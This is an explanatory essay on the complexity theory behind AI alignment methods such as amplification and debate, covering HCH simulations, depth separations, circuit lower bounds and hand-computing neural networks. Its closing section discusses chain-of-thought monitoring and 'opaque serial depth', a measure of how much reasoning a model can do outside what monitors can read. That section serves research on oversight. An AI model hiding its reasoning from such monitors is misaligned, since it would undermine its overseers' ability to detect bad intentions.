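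The person at the top only needs to know a number of steps within which the machine is sure to stop. A stopped machine stays in its final state, so asking for the state at that step gives the verdict. Messages stay short because a step number up to 2ⁿ takes about n binary digits. If the running time were doubly exponential, the step number alone would make a message exponentially long, and the method would fail.

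A commenter sketched a similar proof, numbering the cells from a fixed point on the tape. Each question still depends on a fixed number of questions about earlier times.

### The size of the simulation

The proof doesn't depend on how many people the tree contains, but the number is easy to work out. Let S(i) be the number of questions in the tree for a state question, and C(i) the number for a cell question. Then S(0) = C(0) = 1, and at most:

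S(i) = 1 + S(i − 1) + 2C(i − 1)

C(i) = 1 + S(i − 1) + C(i − 1)

The values of S are 4, 11, 28, 69, 168 and so on, growing by a factor that approaches 1 + √2, or about 2.4, with each step. People can skip a question whenever j + h = 0, but this slows the growth only slightly. If the head always moves in the same direction, for example, the factor falls to about 2.25.

There are far fewer distinct questions. At k steps before the end, people can ask one state question and at most 2k cell questions, because the distance from the head can grow by only one cell per step. Adding 1 + 2k for every k from 0 to T gives an upper bound of (T + 1)² distinct questions.

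| Steps simulated (T) | Questions in the tree, at most | Distinct questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10³⁸ | 10,201 |
| 1,024 | a number with 393 digits | 1,050,625 |

If a machine takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of n bits, the tree can have about 2.4 to the power 2ⁿ questions, which is doubly exponential, but the number of distinct questions is only exponential, about 4ⁿ. In the last row of the table, where n = 10, a program could fill in the million or so distinct answers in well under a second, but no tree of people could answer every question in the unshared version.

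With pointers, people can go back to asking one question each. Each person carries out one step and passes on the rest of the tape unread, as in Ought's sketch. The tape can now have any length, so this works for every problem that some program is guaranteed to answer eventually, a class that complexity theorists call R.

| How people handle the tape | Class within reach | Questions for T steps |
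|---|---|---|
| One person works alone | P | 1 |
| The whole tape is in every question | PSPACE | about T |
| One cell per question, no sharing | EXP | up to about 2 × 2.4^T |
| One cell per question, with sharing | EXP | up to (T + 1)² |
| Pointers to the tape | R | about T |

### What a builder can learn from the classes

The classes show which restrictions on messages matter when we ignore the tree's size. Sharing answers does not raise the class, because M would answer a repeated question the same way anyway. Pointers let people work on material too large to describe, which raises the class. All the results are lower bounds, so a method could solve problems outside its listed class.

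A builder can learn much less from these classes about how many questions must be answered. HCH without pointers has the same class whether or not answers are shared, but 1,024 steps take about a million questions with sharing and far more than there are atoms in the observable universe without it. Researchers are now asking for finer estimates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists an open problem about a form of debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The size of one circuit in that method depends on depth, branching and the acceptable error, among other things, and AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of these factors.

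The proofs also assume that H already has a program for the problem, since H has to know the machine's rule to carry out a step. Anyone with the program could run it on a computer and get the same answer without the tree. People usually want a powerful AI to help with problems for which nobody has a program. One commenter's example was estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design. An AI might invent a fast new method for this, which would show that the problem had been in P all along. The commenter also pointed out that a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't have the proof.

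### Whether anyone could build such a system

Another commenter used these high complexity classes to object to amplification and similar methods. The commenter argued that perfectly trained versions of these methods would solve problems outside P, and that nobody can build a machine that does this in practice. The existing safety arguments are about those perfectly trained versions, so they would not show that any system people could actually train is safe.

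A reply in the thread pointed out that this assumes PSPACE contains problems outside P. The later EXP result makes that assumption unnecessary for HCH, because theorists have proved that some problems in EXP are not in P.

Hubinger agreed with the gist and accepted that arguments about the ideal don't necessarily carry over to real models. Hubinger thought this wasn't necessarily bad news for the methods, because researchers can look for guarantees that hold even when training falls short of the ideal.

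Someone summarizing the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* rejected the literal reading and took P to stand for whatever H can solve. The objection's first premise then becomes the much less plausible claim that no machine can solve a problem that H cannot. The summarizer compared the results with proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has either, but an algorithm with such a proof is a better starting point than one without it. The summarizer still found the amplification proofs less convincing than the corresponding one for debate, because nobody expects amplification to work by simulating Turing machines.

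The objection seems right about the hardest questions. Even with sharing, a machine that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on a 100-bit input could require about 10⁶⁰ distinct answers, so no model will learn them all by following Hubinger's strategy. The objection is weaker for questions that resemble the random lists, where the tree is small and a model could plausibly come close to the ideal. Telling the two kinds of question apart is hard. A guarantee of the sort Hubinger wants would have to cover what a model does with questions it has not learned to answer, and neither proof covers that.

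### Keeping answers on a sheet

The common sheet does what Ought calls caching. In the chain of 64 definitions, people using the sheet make 113 requests. They work out 58 of these and look up the other 55. If they ask for two variables at the same time, the sheet also has to show which questions somebody is already working on, or two people will start on the same one.

Variable names always match exactly, but people often word similar questions differently. A simple cache would treat "When was the bridge built?" and "How old is the bridge?" as different questions, even though they need the same fact. A question may also come with a budget, and the best answer with ten calls left may differ from the best answer with a thousand. Ought suggests training software to recognize when two questions probably mean the same thing. This would save more work than a simple cache, but a wrong match would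 give someone the answer to a different question.

A mistake on the sheet reaches everyone who uses that entry. In the plain tree, different people answer the same question, so their disagreements could reveal a mistake, but nobody can compare their answers. Sharing is still much more reliable in the chain, because there are so few answers to get right. If people independently get one question in a thousand wrong, all 58 shared answers are right about 94% of the time. At that rate, people in the plain tree would make more than a billion mistakes. If changing an input of f usually changes the result, the plain tree's final answer would be hardly better than a guess.

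Ought notes that more calls to H mean a greater chance that one of them fails, so a design has to increase reliability along with capability. Sharing answers frees up labor for that. Three people could answer each of the 58 questions, giving 174 answers in total, and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the whole sheet is right about 99.98% of the time.

### Keeping answers in a trained model

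Distillation also stores answers, but in the parameters of the model X. Once X can evaluate variables 62 and 63, H can find variable 64 from two of X's answers, without recomputing the tree below them. In the 2018 setup, producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X. Training started with lists of eight variables, and the lists grew longer whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers.

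A sheet can return only answers that somebody has written down, whereas X can answer a question about a list it has never seen. This difference matters when there are too many answers to store. A machine that takes 2³⁰ steps could require about 10¹⁸ distinct answers, so X would have to learn a pattern in them. The pattern might hold for most questions but fail for some, and X would answer those as readily as the rest.

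Christiano and colleagues observed that X is also always less accurate than H working with X, because X learns by imitating that combination. The errors can build up along a chain. If X learns each new definition correctly 99% of the time when the earlier values are right, it gets all 56 definitions in the chain right only about 57% of the time.

Training keeps producing new answers with better versions of X, so a wrong answer in X can improve later, unlike an entry on a sheet that nobody revisits. Christiano and colleagues also let H return a question mark when the answers from X were inconsistent or inconclusive, which kept some bad guesses out of the training data. They had H consult a running average of recent versions of X, and early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

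After training, X gives its answers without the subquestions behind them. Someone who doubts an entry on a sheet can look up the two values it came from. They can also ask X for the values behind one of its answers and check whether they fit, but X may not have used them. X may also have had little practice with long chains, since in the random lists of 2018 a reference usually led back to a given value within a few steps.

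## Parity and the sawtooth function: what a limit on depth costs

The chain of 64 definitions takes dozens of levels of questions, whether or not people share their answers. If a designer can use only a few levels, adding more people may not make up for the lost depth. Theorists have proved that, for some functions, a deep network needs few gates while every shallow network built from the same kind of gate needs exponentially many. Such a result is called a depth separation. Depth separations are good evidence that flattening a deep computation can make it much larger, but each one holds for a particular kind of gate, and a person is a different kind.

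### Parity with AND and OR gates

The parity of a string of n bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose a two-layer circuit computes parity with an OR gate on top of AND gates, each of which checks that certain bits have certain values. If an AND gate didn't check one of the bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output. So every AND gate has to check all n bits, and therefore outputs 1 for exactly one string. Half of the 2ⁿ strings have an odd number of ones, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or 512 for ten bits.

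With more layers, the circuit can work in blocks. It finds the parity of each block, then treats the results as a shorter string and repeats. A block takes two layers, but c rounds of blocks take only c + 1, because the OR gates at the top of one round can merge with OR gates at the bottom of the next, and likewise for AND gates. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) gives the size as s × 2^(s^(1/c)) for s bits. Counting the gates for a million bits, without the NOT gates, gives these totals:

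| Layers | Bits per block | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | a number with 301,030 digits |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰⁴ |
| 4 | 100 | about 10³⁴ |
| 7 | 10 | about 114 million |
| 21 | 2 | about 4 million |

Håstad proved in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* that shallow circuits cannot do much better. By the version of the theorem in *Separating Circuits* (2021), which has an explicit constant, a circuit of depth d ≥ 2 that computes the parity of n bits has at least 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10) gates. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and the AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) proves a version for each fixed depth and all sufficiently large n in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

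For a million bits and three layers, the explicit bound is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ gates. For seven layers it is only two gates. The theorem describes how fast the size grows with the number of bits when the depth is fixed, and a million bits is too few for it to give a useful bound at seven layers.

The proof works by setting most of the bits at random to simplify the circuit. After that, one can almost always rewrite an AND of small ORs as an OR of small ANDs, where "small" means reading at most s bits. This is Håstad's switching lemma. The new ORs merge with the ORs in the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer. The chance that a given gate can't be rewritten is at most 2⁻ˢ, so if the circuit has fewer than 2ˢ gates, there is a chance that all of them can be. The simplified circuit still computes the parity of the remaining bits, or its opposite.

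Only two layers now remain, and each bottom gate reads at most s bits. But in a two-layer parity circuit, each bottom gate must read every free bit, so at most s bits can be free. The first round leaves about one bit in 10 free, and each of the d − 2 later rounds leaves about one in 10s. About n/(10 × (10s)^(d−2)) bits are therefore free, which is more than s whenever s is below n^(1/(d−1))/10. For such s this is a contradiction, so the circuit must have at least 2ˢ gates.

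*Criticality of AC⁰ formulae* (2022) recounts that Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, had already ruled out polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth for parity. Later work showed that small shallow circuits agree with parity on barely more than half of all strings, so they cannot approximate it. Håstad also found functions that a small circuit of depth k can compute but that need exponential size at depth k − 1.

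### People as parity gates

A person can find the parity of ten bits in a few seconds. For a million bits, 100,000 people can take ten bits each, 10,000 more can take ten of those answers each, and so on up to one person at the top. This tree has 111,111 people in six levels. Håstad's bound does not apply to it, because each person computes a small parity directly instead of listing cases. The seven-layer circuit above uses about 1,024 gates in place of each person, 512 for the parity of the block and 512 for its opposite.

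The tree is still limited by how many bits it can read, as with the 100,000-word book. If each person reads ten bits or answers, three levels cover at most 1,000 bits. Parity depends on every bit, so on random strings a tree that misses even one does no better than a coin toss. Few judgments are this sensitive to a single missing bit. If 55% of the million bits are ones, a random sample of 1,000 bits correctly shows that ones are in the majority more than 99.9% of the time.

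Each person can cover more of the input by reading more bits. At one bit per second, a person reads 1,000 bits in about 17 minutes, and then two levels and 1,001 people are enough.

Computing parity also requires very accurate people, because a single wrong answer anywhere in the tree reverses the result. If the 111,111 people make mistakes independently, each can get only about one question in a million wrong for the final answer to be right 90% of the time.

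Håstad's bound doesn't limit neural networks either. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that two layers and about n neurons are enough to compute the parity of n bits. Neuron i outputs 1 if at least i of the bits are ones. The output neuron adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. With five ones it gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with six it gets 0. For a million bits this takes about a million neurons, but each has to read all million bits, which no person could do in 15 minutes.

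### The sawtooth

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proved a depth separation that does cover neural networks. The most common gate in these networks is the ReLU, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof uses a function built from the tent map, which sends x to 2x if x is at most 1/2 and to 2 − 2x if it is larger. Between 0 and 1, the map's graph is a single tent. Applying the map twice gives two tents, three times gives four, and k times gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ tents in a row, like the teeth of a saw, with 2ᵏ straight pieces in total.

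For every whole number k ≥ 1, Telgarsky's theorem gives a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ nodes differs from it by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 nodes, and a network with 20 layers cannot get closer to it than 1/64 on average, even with a million nodes. For k up to 12, the theorem only rules out shallow networks that have fewer nodes than the deep one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version with a smaller gap in depth, in which a network with about L² layers cannot be approximated by networks with L layers and 2ᴸ nodes.

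The proof counts the straight pieces in a function's graph. Telgarsky showed in the earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) that the sum of two functions has at most as many pieces as the two have in total, but feeding one into the other can multiply their piece counts. A ReLU network with l layers of m nodes therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces. This bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of nodes per layer.

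The sawtooth crosses the height 1/2 once in every piece. A function with far fewer pieces must stay on one side of 1/2 over long stretches where the sawtooth keeps crossing, so the two are on opposite sides nearly half the time. Because the teeth are equally wide and equally tall, this produces a large average error.

For 30 repetitions of the tent map, the sawtooth has 2³⁰ pieces, or about 1.07 billion. A network can do several repetitions in one layer by building all their pieces at once. If l hidden layers share the 30 repetitions equally, each needs 2^(30/l) nodes:

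| Hidden layers | Repetitions per layer | Nodes per layer | Nodes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 15 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 6 | 64 | 320 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 80 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 60 |

By Telgarsky's count, a network with the same number of layers needs at least half as many nodes per layer. As with parity, nearly all the added nodes come from the last few reductions in depth. Cutting the depth from 30 to 5 adds 260 nodes, while cutting it from 2 to 1 adds more than a billion.

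### Thirty people or one formula

Thirty people in a chain can compute the same function. Each receives a number, doubles it, subtracts the result from 2 if the result is more than 1, and passes on the answer. At half a minute per step, one person could do all 30 steps in 15 minutes. Each doubling also doubles any error in x, so if x is given to 12 decimal places, the final answer is accurate to about 0.0005. The messages never get longer, since doubling a number adds no decimal places.

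Someone who knows the pattern can skip the chain. After 30 repetitions, the height of the sawtooth at x is

|2(2²⁹x − round(2²⁹x))|

where "round" means the nearest whole number. For x = 0.1, we multiply by 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 and get 53,687,091.2. The nearest whole number is 0.2 away, so the answer is 0.4. The chain gives the same result, since it goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and reaches 0.4 at every even step after the first.

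This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem limits what a gate can do. Telgarsky's "semi-algebraic" gates can test the signs of t polynomials and output a polynomial that depends on the results. They include the ReLU, gates that pick the largest of several inputs, and the yes-or-no splits of a decision tree. The number of nodes the theorem allows the shallow network is 2ᵏ divided by t and by the degrees of the polynomials. A gate that rounds numbers as large as 2²⁹ has about half a billion places where its output jumps, so t is about half a billion. A person can do the work of this gate with one long multiplication, although it counts as an enormous number of ordinary gates in Telgarsky's bound.

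The formula works because every step in the chain is identical. If each of the 30 people folded the number at a different, arbitrary place, there might be no shortcut, and somebody would then have to take the steps one after another. Even for the sawtooth, somebody has to find the formula before anyone can use it.

The effect of limiting depth also depends on how we measure a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses the size of the weights instead of the number of neurons. By this measure, a network that computes a sawtooth with L repetitions has size at least (2ᴸ − 1) × 2ᴸ at any depth, which is more than 10¹⁸ for L = 30, so depth brings little or no benefit. The deep network has few neurons, but it still has to produce an extremely steep function, just as the people in the chain have to start with many digits.

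### Two layers against three

Eldan and Shamir found a separation that needs only one extra layer and a much less steep function. A two-layer network here has one layer of neurons and an output that can only add up their results with weights. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they proved that there is a function g and a way of drawing random inputs with these properties:

- A three-layer network computes g with a number of neurons per layer that grows as d^(19/4).
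- Every two-layer network with at most c × e^(cd) neurons has an average squared error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive number that does not depend on d.

The theorem holds for weights of any size in the two-layer network and for almost every kind of neuron in use, including the ReLU and neurons that output only 0 or 1. It does not give the value of c, so we cannot work out how large d must be before the two-layer network becomes impractical.

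The function g depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector, and rises and falls repeatedly as the length grows. Three layers can easily approximate it. The first approximately squares each coordinate, the second adds the squares and applies the right function to the total, and the third outputs the result.

In a two-layer network, each neuron responds to a single weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies in only one direction. Eldan and Shamir used the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. After they account for the random inputs, the network's waves all lie within narrow tubes through the origin, one for each neuron. In many dimensions, a tube covers an exponentially small share of directions. A function that depends only on the input's length has waves spread evenly over all directions, so the network needs exponentially many neurons to cover them.

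Eleven people could compute a function of this kind for 100 inputs. Ten of them each square ten numbers and add up the squares, and the person at the top adds the ten totals and computes the function from the result. This tree has only two levels, but its people do more than the theorem allows a neuron to do. To match a two-layer network, each person below could report only a quantity that depends on one weighted sum of the 100 numbers, and the person at the top could only add the reports. The three-layer network is much larger than the tree of people. For 100 inputs, it has about 100^(19/4), or 3 billion, neurons per layer, ignoring any constant factor, though a more careful construction might need fewer.

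### Whether training finds deep functions

As with the doubling method for permutations, a network deep enough to compute a function still has to learn it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied networks that classify points by whether they belong to a fractal, a shape made of smaller copies of itself. One example is the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining segment, and so on at every level.

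A deep network can fold the copies in a fractal on top of each other, so later layers process them all at once. For a fractal with n levels, made of r copies in d dimensions, a network with 2n + 1 layers and 5dr neurons per layer makes no errors. A shallow network has to process the copies separately, and the width it needs grows exponentially with n divided by its depth.

Whether training succeeds depends on where the points outside the fractal lie. If many are in the large gaps from the first levels, even a rough outline of the fractal classifies them correctly, and training can start from there. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, a network with random starting weights almost certainly treats each tiny segment as a unit. Small changes to the weights then make no difference to the error, so gradient descent, which relies on such differences, can't improve the network. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz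 proved that for Cantor sets with enough levels, a network trained this way gets half the answers wrong, with high probability.

The theorem only takes effect for extremely fine detail. For five layers of 100 neurons and a 1% chance of an exception, the formula gives about 42 levels. The remaining segments are then about 10⁻²⁰ wide, much narrower than the gaps between ordinary double-precision numbers near 1. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz saw the effect with only five levels, when they trained networks on 50,000 points from two-dimensional fractals. The best five-layer networks made almost no errors when the outside points were spread over all levels, and did much worse when the points were concentrated at the finest level. On the Sierpinski triangle, though, the spread of the points seemed to have no effect when the networks were wide enough.

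They conjecture that, in general, if shallow networks can hardly beat chance on a task, gradient-based training will fail on it even with a deep network. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that hidden permutations become feasible to learn once training includes shorter examples. If the conjecture is right, then for any task a network has learned through gradient-based training, some shallower network does noticeably better than chance. That is mildly encouraging for trees with few levels, but the shallower network may still do much worse than the deep one.

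People have a different difficulty with the Cantor set. Someone who writes x in base 3 only has to look for a 1 among its first n digits, so one person can check 42 levels in a minute or two. But that person already knows the rule, and someone who saw only labeled points might do no better than the network.

### Why stronger separations are hard to prove

Modern networks have far more than three layers, and it would be useful to know what the additional layers contribute. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, considered networks whose depth stays fixed while their size grows polynomially with the number of inputs. Theorists had proved that such networks can do things at depth 3 that they cannot do at depth 2, but no theorem at the time showed that a greater fixed depth, even 100, let them do anything more.

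Vardi and Shamir showed that separating ReLU networks by depth would also settle old problems about threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of bits is positive and 0 otherwise. Under mild assumptions about the function and its inputs, separating networks of depth k from those of some larger fixed depth, for any k ≥ 4, would separate threshold circuits of depth k − 2 from deeper ones. They proved this by converting a network with arbitrarily large weights into a somewhat deeper one with small weights, in which most of the layers form a threshold circuit. Replacing that circuit with a shallower one would make the network shallower too.

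A further obstacle applies from k = 6 upward. Many lower bounds are natural proofs, which work by finding a property that is easy to test, that most functions have, and that no function with a small circuit has. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can probably compute functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. If so, no such property exists for these circuits, because testing for it would tell those functions from random ones. The obstacle does not apply to separating depth 3 from a larger depth, although Vardi and Shamir showed that this would need new examples. In all the separations they knew of for continuous inputs, the function depended only on the length of the input or on one coordinate, and for such functions no larger fixed depth has an advantage over 3.

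Telgarsky's theorem avoids these difficulties because it compares a fixed depth with a growing one. It also uses the fact that a single real number can have any number of digits, each of which affects the sawtooth. Nobody had proved the corresponding statement for threshold circuits, whose inputs are separate bits.

A new separation of the kind Vardi and Shamir studied needs a lower bound that grows faster than every polynomial, and recent bounds for threshold circuits are still well short of that. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) gives a function of n bits that needs about n^2.5 gates at depth 2, where the previous record was below n². *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that another function needs close to n³ wires at depth 2, even if the circuit only has to do slightly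 better than guessing.

### Circuit lower bounds in late 2026

AI systems have recently proved several lower bounds that had been out of reach for decades. These are bounds on the total number of gates, for circuits of any depth. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described one of the most important in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 23 November, the AI company Anthropic proved that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuit made of addition and multiplication gates, and OpenAI proved it later that day. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant has the same products, half of them with minus signs, and small circuits can compute it.

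Anthropic's bound for an n × n table grows as exp((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, while the best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates. The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. If the constant is 1, the bound for n = 1,000 is about 500,000 gates, fewer than the table's 1,000,000 entries.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), posted the next day, Aaronson reported OpenAI's proof that the Fourier transform of N numbers takes about N√(log N) linear gates, with upper and lower bounds that match apart from a small correction in the exponent. The standard method since the 1960s splits the problem into two halves, much as a tree of people would, and needs on the order of N log N gates, so this obvious split does not use the fewest gates. For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

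OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, published at the same time, contained another lower bound that the company had not pointed out. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. A circuit that checks whether all n items in a list are different needs at least n times some power of log n gates. All earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to n. OpenAI stated the result for a different type of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a Lean proof that extends it to Boolean circuits with two inputs per gate. The exact power of log n is unknown.

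Unlike Håstad's bound, the bounds on Boolean circuits apply to people whatever rules they follow. If a circuit with B two-input gates could imitate one person for 15 minutes, a tree of p people would amount to a circuit with about p × B gates. A function that needs S gates would therefore need at least S/B people. For a list of a million items, the best bounds proved so far show only that S is at least a few million. Imitating a person would surely take billions of gates, so the resulting lower bound is less than one person.

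P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, is still open, though Aaronson now expects a proof before long. He thinks the proofs about the permanent avoid the natural-proofs obstacle because they end with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing a function that differs from every function on a list. If similar arguments work for threshold circuits, they could determine what a network gains from its fourth layer and beyond, but none of the results he describes does this.

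## A trained neural network calculated by people

We can't yet determine from the proved lower bounds how many people it takes to match a trained network. But an upper bound is easy to find, because people can do the network's arithmetic by hand.

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. Each unit multiplies 1,000 values by weights set during training and adds up the products. Suppose also that a person can do 100 multiplications and add up the results in a 15-minute session. That leaves nine seconds to do each multiplication and add the result, which is fast without a calculator.

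Each unit then takes ten people for the products and an eleventh to add their subtotals. The network has 10,000 units, so it takes 110,000 sessions, or 27,500 hours of work. Each layer takes two levels of people, so the whole network takes 20. If 10,000 people work at the same time, the answer is ready in five hours.

These figures assume people post each unit's value where everyone working on the next layer can see it. Without sharing, each unit needs its own copy of all the calculations below it. The table compares the work for one unit in the top layer.

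| Layers | Sessions with sharing | Sessions without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11,011 | 11,011 |
| 3 | 22,011 | about 11 million |
| 5 | 44,011 | about 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 99,011 | about 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

With two layers, sharing makes no difference, because the top unit uses each value below it only once. From the third layer on, each extra layer multiplies the work required without sharing by 1,000. The number of paths from a top unit down to the inputs is the fan-in raised to the power of the number of layers, which here is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰.

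As in the chain of 64 definitions, people can also avoid the copying by sending longer messages. The person in charge of layer 10 asks one question about layer 9 and gets back all 1,000 values. That person sends the values to ten people, who take 100 units each. Each of them divides the work among ten more people, and so on, until everyone at the bottom has 100 multiplications. Each layer then takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people, about as many as with sharing. But this works only if people can forward 1,000 numbers without writing them out again.

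### Polynomial size with a large exponent

A tree without sharing is a formula. Theorists would call the size of this one polynomial, because of a general result about networks whose depth stays fixed while their inputs grow.

The first step is to turn the network into a threshold circuit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. The circuit's depth grows in proportion to the number of layers.

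The second step uses a standard argument to replace each threshold gate with two-input gates. A threshold gate has to count its inputs, which two-input gates can do by repeatedly replacing three numbers with two that have the same sum. Each round takes a fixed number of levels and removes a third of the numbers, so the count takes about log n rounds. If the threshold circuit has k layers, the new circuit has a depth of about c × k × log₂ n, for some constant c. Copying every shared gate turns this circuit into a tree of the same depth. A tree of two-input gates with depth D has at most 2ᴰ inputs at the bottom, so the resulting formula has size at most 2^(ck log₂ n), which equals n^(ck).

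For a fixed number of layers, the formula's depth is logarithmic and its size is polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of layers. In the example, people adding 1,000 products two at a time need ten levels, so ten layers need 100 levels of additions. A tree that deep has up to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is close to the number of routes. Doubling the width to 2,000 units multiplies the number of routes by about a thousand, while doubling the number of layers squares it, to 10⁶⁰.

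TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of this kind can solve. NC¹ is the class that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth on the order of log n, as *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) explains. The result puts transformers with a fixed number of layers inside both classes. The result doesn't depend much on rounding, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the first step to far more precision than anyone uses in practice. With less precision, transformers become weaker. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can't average over all n positions accurately enough to count, and can compute only what fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can. By Håstad's theorem, such a transformer could not compute parity for long inputs.

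The theorem rules out exponential growth, but a formula of size n¹⁰ is already too large for people to evaluate when n is 1,000. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a much smaller formula might exist, but nobody knows how to find one for a typical trained network.

### One move in a chess game

Some networks play chess well without searching through future moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to estimate the chance of winning after a given move. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. In fast games on the website Lichess, its rating was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the difference, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings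 may not be comparable, that programs don't resign lost positions, and that programs take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes than people do.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a network with 243 million weights and 15 layers that ranks all the moves in a single run. On a common scale it has a rating of 2347, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and both solve 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles. Monroe and Chalmers put the work at 12.8 billion operations per move for their network and 427 billion for the older one, assuming 20 legal moves. These figures fit a count of roughly one multiplication per weight for each token of input, where a token is a square of the board or a character in its description. At 100 multiplications per session, people would need this much time for one move:

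| | Ruoss and colleagues | Monroe and Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 427 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Sessions of 15 minutes | 4.27 billion | 128 million |
| Hours of work | 1.07 billion | 32 million |
| Working years of 2,000 hours | about 534,000 | 16,000 |

Adding the subtotals would take roughly another tenth. Each layer of Monroe and Chalmers' network contains several weighted sums in a row, so it takes about a dozen levels of people. The 15 layers take about 180 levels in total. The move would be ready after 45 hours if up to 2.7 million people worked at once.

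All of this assumes that people share results instead of recalculating them each time they are needed. In each layer, at least 2⁴⁸ routes lead from one output value to the layer's inputs, so 15 layers have at least 2⁷²⁰ routes, a number with 217 digits. Longer messages would no longer be a practical way to avoid the copying, because a layer outputs 1,024 values for each of the 64 squares, and a person reading 200 numbers a minute would need about five and a half hours to read them all. People would need a common sheet or pointers to share the results.

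### Opaque serial depth

AI safety researchers have another reason to measure the depth of a network. Current language models write out much of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other AI models can check it for signs of bad intentions. A transformer has only a fixed number of layers for each token, so a long line of reasoning has to pass through the written text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring how much serial computation a model can do before it has to write something down.

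A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through its computation, drawn as a circuit, that passes through no point people can read, such as a written token. Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the polynomial-size circuit whose longest such path is shortest. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could compute the same function.

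A gate in their circuits does one operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, which needs a circuit of depth 9. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to replace negative numbers with 0. The second takes four steps because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two. The output takes three.

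Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so all published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get upper bounds between 4,490 and 11,662 steps. The length of the text adds little to the depth, accounting for only 120 of the 4,490 steps in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, even at the maximum of about 32,000 tokens.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a version with stronger gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, with the model's weights built in, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. A gate can therefore multiply two values by their weights, add the products and replace a negative total with 0 in one step. By this measure, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954, less than half the earlier figure.

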